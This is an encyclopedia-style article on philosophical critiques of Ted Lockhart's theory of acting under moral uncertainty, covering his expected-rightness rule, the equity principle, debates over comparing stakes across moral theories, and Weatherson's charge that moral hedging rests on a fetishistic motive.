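# Critiques of Ted Lockhart's account of acting under moral uncertainty: Ross, Sepielli, Weatherson, Harman and Hedden

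## What Lockhart proposed

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral claims or theories are true, even when one knows the relevant facts. A juror who knows exactly what happened may still be unsure whether it was wrong, which is different from being unsure whether the defendant fired the gun. The juror has to reach a verdict in either case, and philosophers who write on moral uncertainty ask whether moral doubt should affect a person's choices in the way factual doubt does.

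Moral theologians debated a version of the problem of moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. A handful of papers, several of them about abortion, revived the subject in the late twentieth century, but the sustained modern debate began with Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Lockhart applied decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to moral doubt and concluded that people should sometimes act against what they feel to be right.

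In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, a review for the journal *Mind*, Weatherson (2002) used a simple choice of dinner to show how much the book's main principle demands. A diner is fairly sure that eating steak is morally permissible. She has heard the arguments against eating meat and does not accept them, but she still has some doubt. She has no doubt that eating tofu is permissible. According to the principle, her small doubt about steak is enough to require her to order the tofu. The example is Weatherson's own, since Lockhart does not discuss vegetarianism.

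### Credence, expected value and three kinds of ought

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The diner might have a credence of 0.95 that steak is permissible and a credence of 1 that tofu is.

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each value weighted by one's credence that the outcome will come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a worked version of a well-known case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without quite curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. If the partial cure is worth 90, the perfect cure 100 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0 (half of 100 plus half of −100), while drug A has an expected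 value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. Under a rule of doing whatever is most likely to be best, she would prescribe B or C instead.

Moral hedging extends the reasoning in Jill's case from doubt about pharmacology to doubt about morality. A person hedges when she chooses an act because it limits the expected wrong across the theories she takes seriously. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, gives the example of someone who thinks eating meat is probably permissible but may be gravely wrong. She seems to have some reason to avoid it, and that reason gets stronger the more likely she thinks it is to be wrong and the worse she thinks the wrong would be.

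Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, draws distinctions that help explain in what sense she "should" avoid eating meat if eating it is in fact fine. Suppose a friend has a headache, and you have some pills that may be painkillers or may be rat poison. What you objectively ought to do depends on what the pills really are. What you subjectively ought to do depends on what you believe about them, so if you think poison is a serious possibility, you ought to keep them in your pocket, even if they are in fact aspirin. Now suppose instead (this variation is not Hedden's) that you know the pills are harmless sugar, you expect them to work only if you lie about what they are, and you cannot decide whether a kind lie is wrong. That last doubt affects neither what you objectively ought to do nor what you subjectively ought to do. Both depend on whether kind lies are in fact wrong, whatever you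 believe about them. An ought that also took account of your moral doubt would be what Hedden calls super-subjective. In these terms, Lockhart's rules are an account of what people super-subjectively ought to do.

### From the most probably permissible act to expected rightness

Lockhart's starting rule is to do whatever one is most confident is morally permissible. This rule is easily confused with a cruder policy, which he named "My Favourite Theory", of following the moral theory one finds most credible and ignoring the rest. The two can lead to different acts. Suppose someone has credence of 0.4 in a theory that permits only act X, and of 0.3 in each of two other theories that permit only act Y. She would do X under My Favourite Theory but Y under Lockhart's rule, because she is 0.6 confident that Y is permissible.

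Lockhart's starting rule and My Favourite Theory also differ where one option is morally safe. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, describe a woman, Sue, who is 51 per cent confident that ending her pregnancy is permissible, thinks that if it is wrong it is akin to murder, and is sure that carrying the pregnancy to term is permissible. My Favourite Theory permits the abortion, which Barry and Tomlin find highly implausible. Lockhart's rule does not, because Sue is more confident that carrying the pregnancy to term is permissible. When one option is certainly permissible, his rule excludes any option whose permissibility is in doubt, so it would exclude the abortion even if she were 99 per cent confident that it was permissible.

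This rule doesn't account for how wrong an act might be. Hedden gives a variant in which neither option is safe. Someone is 51 per cent confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49 per cent confident that it would be monstrous. If we count only the chances of acting rightly, having the abortion comes out ahead by two percentage points. As in Jill's case, the difference between a slight moral gain and a monstrous act doesn't affect the result.

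Lockhart amended the rule in three ways, which Weatherson sets out in his review. Under one of these amendments, where rightness comes in degrees, one should maximise expected moral rightness. To calculate an act's expected rightness, one multiplies its degree of rightness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. This is the change that makes hedging in the full sense possible, and most of the later debate is about it.

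Another amendment is a fallback for people who cannot work out which act has the highest expected rightness, perhaps because they have no clear view of their own credences. They should choose the act that most probably maximises expected rightness or, in the more general version, the act with the highest expected expected rightness, which is the probability-weighted average of the expected rightness values it might have. The two versions can disagree, as a constructed case shows. Suppose that steak rates 10 if eating meat is permissible and 0 if it is wrong, and that tofu rates 9 either way. The diner cannot tell whether her credence that meat is wrong is 0.05 or 0.3. On the low figure steak has the higher expected rightness, 9.5 against 9. On the high figure tofu does, 9 against 7. If she thinks the low figure 60 per cent likely, steak most probably maximises expected rightness, but its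 average over the two figures is 8.5, and tofu's is 9. The simpler version ignores the size of differences in expected rightness, much as ignoring the size of differences in rightness was the problem that degrees of rightness were supposed to fix. Weatherson thought this the most questionable of the amendments but did not think it mattered much.

Lockhart also holds that one should assess whole courses of action rather than single acts. A doctor deciding whether to promise a patient secrecy would compare plans, such as promising and keeping the promise, promising but later breaking it to warn someone in danger, or refusing to promise.

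### Abortion, charity and the gambler

Most of the book consists of case studies on abortion, patient confidentiality, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* and, briefly, charitable giving. Their common theme is that people who cannot agree about what is right may still agree about what to do while they are unsure. If so, applied ethicists can give sound practical advice without first resolving disputes that look intractable.

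The argument about abortion has the same structure as the one about the diner. In most cases, not having an abortion is almost certainly permissible, while there is at least some doubt about whether having one is. So a woman who has any doubt about abortion and wants to do what is most probably permissible should not have one. Weatherson mentions extreme fetal deformity as a possible exception and reports that Lockhart endorses the conclusion for ordinary cases.

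The same reasoning seems to require large gifts to famine relief, because almost nobody doubts that giving is permissible and many people suspect that keeping the money is not. Lockhart replies that giving is not a safe option for some people, because they think their obligations to themselves and those closest to them make it likely enough that giving away a great deal would be very bad. The rule therefore does not recommend that they give. The reply is fair, but it is hard to limit to charity. A woman who has some credence that continuing a pregnancy would wrong her existing children, or herself, has no safe option either. Whether the two cases differ depends on how much credence those obligations deserve, and one has to settle that before applying the rule.

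Many people would explain the charity case differently, because they regard large donations as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. A rule of maximising expected rightness has no obvious place for this category, since it implies that one should always choose an option with the highest expected rightness. Lockhart accepts this and devotes a chapter to arguing that there are no supererogatory acts. Barry and Tomlin reply that, however good his arguments are, this assumption is too controversial to build into a rule for morally uncertain people, some of whom will have credence in theories that allow for supererogation.

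Lockhart presents all this as an account of rational action. He compares someone who does the right thing against her own better judgement to a gambler who bets his life savings on a long shot and wins. In his view, both choose irrationally, even though things turn out well. Weatherson disputes both the comparison and the idea that the rule is a norm of rationality.

### The equity principle

Maximising expected rightness requires adding up values from different theories, and the sum makes sense only if the values share a unit. That requires an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how the stakes on one theory compare in size with the stakes on another, where the stakes are how much is lost on a given theory by choosing the worse option. Tarsney illustrates the difficulty with an agent who can kill one person to save five, and who divides her credence evenly between utilitarianism and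 a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. If someone proposed that she should kill only if doing so would save at least seven, it is hard to see what would make seven the right threshold rather than six or twelve.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that even a theory with a rich and orderly ranking of options fixes its numbers only up to a choice of zero point and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The problem is therefore more than a shortage of information. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten changes neither which acts it ranks as better nor how the gaps between them compare.

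However, the multiplication can change which option has the higher expected total. In a constructed example, credence is 0.6 in T1, on which A has value 10 and B has value 8, and 0.4 in T2, on which A has value 0 and B has value 10. A's expected value is 6 and B's is 8.8, so B wins. If T1 is instead written in units a tenth of the size, its values become 100 for A and 80 for B. A's total is then 60 and B's is 52, so A wins, even though the theories and the credences are the same as before.

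Lockhart's solution is the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, or equity principle for short. In any one choice, one should treat the best available option on each theory as having the same degree of rightness as the best available option on every other theory, and likewise for the worst. Every theory then has the same amount of rightness at stake. As a formula, applied theory by theory:

scaled value of an option = (its value − lowest available value) ÷ (highest available value − lowest available value)

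The best option on each theory scores 1, the worst scores 0, and anything in between keeps its relative position. If all the options are equally right on some theory, the formula would divide by zero, so Lockhart stipulates that they all count as maximally right. For each option, one then multiplies its scaled value on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results, as before.

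| | T1 (credence 0.6) | T2 (credence 0.4) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original values | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B, original values | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |
| A, scaled | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, scaled | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

After scaling, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so one should choose A. The result is the same whichever units one used for T1, as the principle is meant to ensure. However, scaling also makes T1's gap of 2 and T2's gap of 10 count as equal.

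The scaled totals in the table equal the credences in the two theories. With only two options, this is always so. If a theory ranks one option above the other, the better option scores 1 and the worse scores 0, so maximising expected rightness is the same as doing what is most probably right. In Hedden's case of the slight gain and the monstrous act, the abortion would again have the higher total, 0.51 to 0.49.

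Hedging becomes possible again when a third option falls between the other two. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example with credence split evenly between two theories. Options A, B and C have values 10, 9 and 0 on one theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Before scaling, C has the highest expected value, at 50, against 49.5 for B and 5 for A. After scaling, A and C score 0.5 each and B scores 0.9. The equity principle therefore selects B, which is a close second on both theories.

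Lockhart saw that the principle might look like an ad hoc device for rescuing moral hedging. He defended it by analogy with elections, in which every qualified voter's ballot counts equally however strongly the voter feels. He suggested that the principle likewise sets up a fair competition among moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare it to range voting, in which voters score each candidate on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. They also find it unclear whether Lockhart meant that the stakes on different theories really are equal, or only that one should proceed as if they were when there is no way to compare them. The answer affects how well the voting analogy supports him. On either reading, critics have called the choice of best and worst as the fixed points arbitrary.

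Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli share Lockhart's aim of weighing moral theories by both credence and stakes, but want a better rule for doing it. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject any such rule because they deny that a person's doubts about basic moral principles affect what she ought to do.

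## Can the stakes be compared across moral theories?

Lockhart turned to expected rightness so that people could take account of how much is at stake on each theory, but he then adopted the equity principle, which treats every theory as having the same amount at stake. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, found the book generally convincing but thought this principle implausible. One theory can have much more rightness at stake in a choice than another, but the principle requires us to treat them as equal. With only two options, as the earlier example showed, the stakes then have no effect on the calculation.

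Hedden describes a case in which equal stakes look especially odd. Imagine that we could create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by about as much as a hangnail lowers someone's happiness. Creating them would be an enormous improvement if total happiness is what matters, but would make things very slightly worse if average happiness is what matters. The equity principle gives the choice the same weight on both views. Hedden argues that nothing supports the claim that the weights are equal, or that they could never differ. He doesn't claim that the choice carries more weight on the total view, because he doubts that such comparisons make sense.

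### What a third option does

In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) added that the principle makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available. Adding an option C to the earlier example, with a value of −90 on T1 and 5 on T2, shows how.

| | T1 (credence 0.6) | T2 (credence 0.4) | Scaled on T1 | Scaled on T2 | Expected total |
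|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.988 |
| C | −90 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

C is worse than B on both theories, so nobody who takes only these theories seriously would choose it. But adding C stretches the range of values on T1 from 2 to 100, so the gap between A and B on T1 shrinks from the whole scale to a fiftieth of it. As a result, one should choose B instead of A. In real life one could nearly always do something terrible, such as attack a passer-by, and whether one lists that option can determine which of two ordinary acts ranks higher.

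Sepielli also objected that the principle can assign inconsistent values to the same option. B's score on T1 is 0 when C is unavailable and 0.98 when C is available, although nothing about B or T1 has changed.

A further charge is that the principle can lead to a dominated course of action, one that is worse on every theory than another available course. In a constructed case, someone chooses between A and B, with C unavailable, and follows the principle by choosing A. She then chooses among D, E and F, which are worth 10, 0 and −990 on T1, and 0, 1 and 0 on T2. After scaling, D totals 0.6 and E totals 0.994, so she chooses E. If the values of the two choices add, A followed by E is worth 10 on T1 and 1 on T2, while B followed by D would have been worth 18 and 10.

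Lockhart has a partial answer, because he holds that one should assess whole courses of action. If the agent had compared the combined plans in a single calculation, a dominated plan could not have ranked first. But to do this, she would have had to know about D, E and F when she chose between A and B.

Sepielli also argues that the principle is arbitrary. Lockhart had defended it as a way of treating theories fairly, by analogy with an election. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli replies that moral theories, unlike voters, cannot be treated fairly or unfairly. He also calls the principle "exogenous" because it imposes a scale on the theories from outside. What a person ought to do then depends partly on which scaling method she has picked, which seems irrelevant. If Lockhart meant the principle only as a fallback for theories that nobody can compare, he avoids the complaint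 that it gets the real stakes wrong, but he still faces the problems about C and about dominated plans.

One could try to repair the principle by scaling each theory to the best and worst acts possible in any situation, rather than those available in the choice at hand. Adding C would then make no difference. Sepielli rejects this version too, and Hedden explains two of its difficulties. Utilitarianism may have no best or worst possible act, since one can always imagine more happiness or more suffering. Also, some theories imply that nothing anyone does matters very much, and scaling such a theory so that its gravest wrong counts as much as utilitarianism's would misrepresent it.

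### Ross on theories that make little difference

In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) calls a theory deflationary if it implies that one's choice among options matters little or not at all. He argues that a person deciding what to do can often "reject" such theories, meaning that she stops using them as a basis for action, even if she still thinks they are probably true.

Ross separates absolutely deflationary theories from relatively deflationary ones. Nihilism, on which no act is better or worse than any other, is absolutely deflationary. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in nihilism and 0.01 in a theory on which A is better than B by 5. The expected difference between A and B is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 5, or 0.05 in favour of A. The result favours A as long as her credence in the second theory is above zero, so she can reason as if nihilism were false.

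A relatively deflationary theory is one on which the choice matters, but less than it does on some rival theory. In such cases, one has to weigh the theories' probabilities against their disparities. Ross defines a theory's disparity as the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. With two options, this is the difference between their values. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that B is better than A by 1, and of 0.1 that A is better than B by 20. The first possibility contributes 0.9 in favour of B and the second 2 in favour of A, so A has the higher expected value even though B is very probably better. With these credences, A has the higher expected value only if the less probable theory's disparity is more than nine times the other's.

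Under the equity principle, B would win by 0.9 to 0.1 whatever the sizes of the gaps. Hedden notes that Ross's conclusion about theories on which little is at stake is impossible if the equity principle is true. Ross's conclusion about nihilism is compatible with the principle. Under Lockhart's stipulation for theories that rank all the options equally, a nihilist theory adds the same amount to every option's total, so the other theories determine which option wins.

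William MacAskill replied to Ross in 2013, in work that *Moral Uncertainty* later drew on. He argued that the principle behind setting nihilism aside leads to cycles of preference. Suppose the principle is that one should prefer A to B if some theory one takes seriously ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. Now imagine someone who divides her credence among three theories, each of which leaves one option unranked. The first ranks A above B, the second ranks B above C, and the third ranks C above A. According to the principle, she should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever option she chooses, she should have preferred another.

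MacAskill also argued that nihilism is infectious. The calculation above treated the difference between A and B on nihilism as zero. But a nihilist may hold that acts have no moral value at all, so there is no number to enter in the sum, not even zero. The expected value of every act is then undefined, even if the agent's credence in nihilism is only one in a million. This is as much a problem for Lockhart as for Ross, since Lockhart's stipulation covers theories on which all acts are equally right but not theories on which no act has any degree of rightness.

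### Sepielli's background ranking

Lockhart, Ross and Sepielli each defended a version of the rule that Hedden calls MITE, for "maximize intertheoretic expectation". Like Lockhart's rule, it weights an act's value on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. But it uses the act's expected value on each theory, so it also covers uncertainty about the facts.

Hedden regards MITE as the only serious candidate for a formal theory of what people super-subjectively ought to do. He argues that it fails, partly because nobody has found a good way to express different moral theories' values in a common unit.

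Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, had proposed to find the unit in judgements the person doesn't doubt. He later illustrated the idea with a shopper who is unsure about buying factory-farmed meat. She is certain that harmlessly raising unskilled workers' wages is slightly better than buying an alternative to the meat, and that buying the alternative is far better than paying for cruelty to humans. She is unsure where buying the meat belongs in this background ranking. Buying the meat would slightly raise farm workers' wages, so if animals' suffering doesn't matter in the relevant way, buying it is on a par with raising wages. If mistreating animals is morally equivalent to mistreating people, buying it is on a par with paying for cruelty to humans.

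Suppose the three items in her ranking have values of 1, 0 and −100 (the numbers are not Sepielli's). Buying the meat is then 1 better than buying the alternative on one theory and 100 worse on the other. She should buy the alternative if her credence that animals matter as much as people is above about 0.01. The stakes now differ between the theories, as Lockhart's critics wanted, and the comparison comes from her own moral beliefs.

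Sepielli's method assumes that if two theories agree on the relative sizes of the gaps in a ranking, those gaps are the same size on both theories. Hedden shows that this leads to contradiction. Suppose there are three worlds with one inhabitant each, at happiness levels of 10, 4 and 2. The total and average views agree that the gap between the first two worlds is three times the gap between the last two, so the method lets us assign the values 10, 4 and 2 on both views. Now double the population of each world and keep everyone's happiness the same. The two views still agree that one gap is three times the other, so the method requires us to give these worlds the same values on both views. But the average view still values them at 10, 4 and 2, while the total view now values them at 20, 8 and 4. No single scale can make the two views match on both the one-person and the two-person worlds.

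The choice of worlds can matter a great deal. Hedden considers a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we set the scale using one-person worlds, we measure the total view by total happiness and the average view by average happiness, and one should adopt the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view. If we instead use worlds with 6 billion people, the policy's gain on the total view is only twice its loss on the average view, and one should reject it if one's credence in the average view is above two thirds. Neither view determines which worlds to use. Hedden adds that some theories may not share any suitable ranking.

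Sepielli accepted the objection, which he credits to Hedden and to the philosopher Toby Ord, and gave up the method. He had also suggested comparing theories through related concepts such as blame. On this proposal, if an act deserves equal blame on two theories, the reasons against it are equally strong on both. Hedden replies that theories can differ on blame for reasons unrelated to the act. For example, on one theory nobody is ever to blame for anything, because blame requires a kind of free will that people lack.

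More recently, Sepielli has held that a comparison can be part of what a person has in mind when she is unsure. He imagines a student who learns how factory farms operate and begins to suspect that they are as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to humans might be less serious than she had thought. Cruelty to humans is as wrong as she always thought on both theories she is considering, so she already has a common scale. Sepielli concedes that in many other cases there may be no comparison, or only one too rough to use.

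### Comparisons as claims about rational choice

Ross suggested that we explain comparisons between theories by what it would be rational to choose. His example is a choice between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap, for someone who is unsure whether to believe a traditional moral theory or that of Peter Singer, the philosopher known for defending animals. To say that the difference in value is a hundred times as great on Singer's theory is to say, among other things, that ordering the wrap would be more rational if and only if one's credence in Singer's theory exceeded 0.01. (The exact figure is 1/101.)

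This gives comparisons a clear meaning, but Hedden objects that it makes MITE circular. We were supposed to use the rule to work out what a person super-subjectively ought to do, given her credences. On Ross's account, we have to know this already in at least some cases before we can fix the numbers that go into the rule.

A defender could treat MITE more modestly, as a way of making such judgements consistent with one another. The philosopher Stefan Riedener has proved that if a person's judgements about these cases obey certain axioms of decision theory, and each theory's ranking of acts does too, then the theories' scales can be chosen so that her judgements match MITE. Many decision theorists understand ordinary expected utility in this way. Hedden replies that people come to ordinary decision theory with plenty of preferences, whereas he has almost no independent intuitions about what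 morally uncertain people ought to do, except in extreme cases. He admits that he is describing only his own intuitions, and readers who find it obvious that the student should avoid factory-farmed meat may disagree. But even they would be using MITE to extend judgements they had already made, whereas Lockhart wanted a rule that people could follow when they had no such judgement.

### Theories that do not fit into the sum

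Sepielli also asked, in his 2006 review, how Lockhart could represent theories on which some good deeds are optional, and Hedden developed the question into a dilemma. Suppose that on some theory donating to charity is admirable but saving the money is also permissible. If we give donating a higher value than saving, MITE requires someone who is certain of this theory to donate, though the theory itself does not. If we give them equal values, a tiny credence in a mild form of egoism, on which saving is slightly better, makes saving compulsory even for someone who is almost certain that donating is more admirable. Hedden is inclined to agree with Lockhart that there are no optional good deeds but, like Barry and Tomlin, thinks this is not enough to defend the rule.

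Absolute prohibitions cause a different difficulty. On some theories, it is wrong to take even the smallest risk of murdering someone for a chance to rescue someone else. No finite value for murder has this result, because a large enough chance of a rescue would always outweigh a small enough chance of murder. If we give murder a value of minus infinity, even the slightest credence in the theory makes it outweigh every other theory. Hedden acknowledges that technical devices can avoid this, but they lead to different recommendations, and he sees no principled way to choose among them.

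### Recent proposals

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* is more hopeful. It treats the lack of a common unit as the "easy" problem and asks what to do about theories that rank acts without implying anything about the gaps between them. Such theories may not deserve any credence, because on such a theory giving $4,999 to a malaria charity would be worse than giving $5,000, and bombing a school would be worse than either, but it would not be true that the bombing was a lot worse. For theories that imply something about gaps, but not enough for exact numbers, the paper recommends using ranges of values. Rules based on ranges can be very permissive, however, and when a theory has no information about gaps at all, they may exclude little more than dominated options.

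Ross has moved away from maximising expected value across theories. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross (2025) argue that the dominant views demand too much, leave no room for optional good deeds and cannot advise people who have credence in indeterminate theories. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to preferences that it is permissible to have. If it is permissible to care more about donating and also permissible to care more about saving, a person may do either. Horton also presents the view as a way to avoid intertheoretic comparisons. However, the view does not settle which preferences a morally uncertain person may have, and much of the old disagreement about stakes could return over that question. Ross (2026) also wrote the chapter on evaluative uncertainty in the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*.

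Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, also takes the numbers from the person making the choice. He suggests using how much she desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it.

Jennifer Rose Carr (2020) proposes doing without theories. On her account, a person divides their credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is, then takes the average. If there are no theories in the calculation, there are no values to compare across them. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the problem returns when we ask how the person could justify those credences. He imagines a man who is unsure whether to eat fish because he cannot decide between Singer and the earlier moral philosopher W. D. Ross. Each has left him a list of numbers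 and told him to maximise their expected value. The man can ignore the theories behind the lists, but he still has no reason to think both lists use the same unit.

Aboodi contrasts him with a woman whose doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. Supposing that animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. Using the same unit, she then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and rates eating at −6 and avoiding at −1. With her credence split evenly, the expected value is −2.5 for eating and −1 for avoiding, so she should avoid the fish. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself with a single unit, and it would be equally justified if she thought of them as theories.

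Aboodi's woman and Sepielli's student can compare the stakes because each is revising a single moral outlook, while the man with two lists is choosing between outlooks that other people devised. This limits what Lockhart can offer applied ethicists. They may be able to advise someone like the student without first settling whether animals matter as much as people, but they would need to know how she compares the wrongs involved. Someone else with the same credences might compare them differently.

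## Weatherson's objection: is moral caution a bad motive?

Weatherson denies that someone who can compare the stakes, as Sepielli's student can, has any duty to let the comparison guide her. He first argued for this in his review of Lockhart, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, using the story of Jane, who is going to visit a sick friend in hospital. On the subway, another passenger convinces her that morality requires impersonal concern for everyone, so she ought to visit whichever patient most needs a visitor. When she arrives, her wish to see her friend is stronger than her new belief, and she visits the friend, feeling a little guilty.

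Jane broke Lockhart's rule, because she did not do what she thought most likely to be permissible. But if the passenger was mistaken, it is hard to say what she did wrong. She did not act immorally, since she did the right thing out of care for her friend. She also did not act imprudently, since she did what she thought would best satisfy her desires. One might call her weak-willed, but might equally admire her common sense. Weatherson concludes that it is unclear what kind of "should" Lockhart's rule contains.

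Lockhart would compare Jane to his lucky gambler. But the gambler wants to back the winner, whichever one that is, while Jane wants to comfort her friend. She would resemble him if she also wanted to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be. In his review, Weatherson allows that a person with this desire may have a prudential reason to follow Lockhart's rule, but he denies that anyone has a duty to have the desire.

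The passenger convinces Jane, at least for a while, so her case counts against acting on one's moral beliefs in general as much as against hedging. The case is also persuasive partly because her motive is appealing. We might judge her differently if she had ignored her new belief in order to go shopping.

### Caring about what is right

The desire Jane lacks is a concern for morality de dicto. In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks explains the term with two people who are in fact obliged to give their spare money to charity. Alicia wants to give hers away and seldom thinks about her obligations. Albert wants to meet his obligations, but he is unsure whether they include giving, and he would rather keep the money. Alicia cares about the right act de re, because what she wants to do is in fact right. Albert cares about it de dicto, because he wants to do what is right, whatever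 that turns out to be.

Weatherson borrowed the charge of fetishism from Michael Smith, who used it for a different purpose in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith argued that good people care directly about such things as honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends, and that to care only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice". He was attacking the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all moved to do it. He thought that, on this view, only a de dicto desire, a desire to do whatever is right, could explain why good people's motives change when they change their minds about morality.

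### The cake, the steak and the abortion

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) defends normative externalism, the view that the most important norms apply to people whatever they believe about those norms. He compares three women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener, but last week she had arsenic in a similar bottle, and she is not quite certain she threw it out. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded that it is permissible, but she has some doubt. Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant, has reached the same conclusion about abortion, with similar doubt.

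All three are right. The bottle contains sweetener, and in the world of the example both the steak and the abortion are permissible. Each woman also has an option that she knows is safe, and her only reason to take it would be to guard against an unlikely mistake. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the syrup, but that Martha and Agnes may go ahead. His opponent needs an argument like this one, which he calls the "Might" argument:

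1. Eating the steak, or having the abortion, might be wrong.
2. Eating vegetables, or continuing the pregnancy, is definitely permissible.
3. (A missing premise.)
4. So Martha should not eat the steak, and Agnes should not have the abortion.

The simplest way to fill the gap is with what Weatherson calls ProbWrong, the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other is definitely permissible. Suppose a woman is certain of ProbWrong, certain that she may eat vegetables, and almost certain that she may eat meat, and she knows that she has these beliefs. She can then deduce that it would be wrong for her to eat meat now, so she should be certain that it is wrong, which contradicts her near-certainty that it is permissible. Anyone who believes ProbWrong and knows what she believes must therefore be certain either that eating meat is wrong or that it is permissible.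 Weatherson finds this absurd, because moral questions like this one are hard and it is reasonable to be unsure about them.

The contradiction arises only if "wrong" has the same sense throughout. Weatherson attributes to Lockhart a version on which choosing what might be wrong is irrational. This version avoids the contradiction, since Martha could be certain that eating steak would be irrational but almost certain that it would not be wrong. Weatherson's case against this version is less decisive. He finds it odd to call Martha irrational but not at all immoral, and he suspects that the principle's appeal comes from ProbWrong. He declines to test every possible replacement, because there would always be another.

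Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, also thinks that we can't tell what Martha should do just from knowing that eating the steak might be wrong. We also need to know how wrong it might be and what reasons she has to eat it. This counts against Lockhart's starting rule but not against expected rightness.

### The art gallery

Martha and Agnes seem to resemble Carla, which makes the "Might" argument tempting. Weatherson instead compares them with people who are unsure what makes their own lives go well. Bob's colleague thinks that welfare consists only of personal love and the appreciation of beauty. Bob is almost sure, rightly, that this is mistaken. Visual art doesn't move him, so he walks past a gallery on his way home, although he has nothing else to do. Bruce would enjoy the gallery, but he would enjoy playing video games with his friends more. He gives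 a little credence to John Stuart Mill's idea that "higher" pleasures such as art are worth more than others, but he plays the games anyway.

Weatherson considers both men rational. By contrast, a man called Ricky would be irrational to put Carla's doubtful syrup into a cake for himself.

| | Unsure about the facts | Unsure about what has value |
|---|---|---|
| Own welfare | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
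| Morality | Carla | Martha, Agnes |

The claim that it is irrational to risk one's welfare for nothing can be read in two ways, which explains the difference between Ricky and Bob. If welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, it is irrational to risk those things for no gain, and Ricky would be risking his life. It does not follow that it is irrational to risk anything that, for all one knows, is part of welfare. Bob gives up only the appreciation of beauty, which is not part of welfare in his world.

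Weatherson adds that Bruce could have gone to the gallery only out of concern for his welfare as such, which would have been perverse. Martha is in the same position. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and by hypothesis she does not have to. The argument, with its unstated link supplied, is this:

1. Only de dicto concern for morality could move Martha to refuse the steak.
2. Such concern is a fault.
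3. Nobody has a duty to follow a rule that she could follow only from a faulty motive.
4. So Martha has no duty to play safe.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, doubts that Bob's case supports any of this. Hardly anyone believes that joyless gallery visits improve a life, so it is hard to imagine Bob's doubt being reasonable. Tarsney suggests a better test, in which someone is fairly confident that a good life is one that feels good from moment to moment, but suspects that being satisfied with it in retrospect also matters. It seems sensible for her to give up a little pleasure now and then for experiences she will remember as more satisfying. Weatherson could reply that she cares directly about being satisfied with her life. But if she can care directly about something that only might matter, perhaps Martha can too.

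### Could Martha refuse the steak for the cow's sake?

Sepielli thinks a person with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved by the suffering itself, though less strongly than if she were certain. People similarly drive to a shop when they are not sure it is open. If asked why she refused the steak, Martha would probably say that eating it might be very wrong. Sepielli thinks this is because citing only the cow's interests would suggest more confidence than she has. He also notes that Smith himself later held that how strongly a moral judgement motivates someone depends partly on how confident they are in it.

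Tarsney describes another possibility, based on work by Jamie Dreier. A good person may want to care, for its own sake, about whatever matters. If she begins to suspect that animals matter, she will try to develop some concern for them, and that concern can then motivate her choice at dinner. Once she cares about animals, her concern no longer depends on the thought that morality requires it, even if her earlier desire to develop that concern might seem fetishistic.

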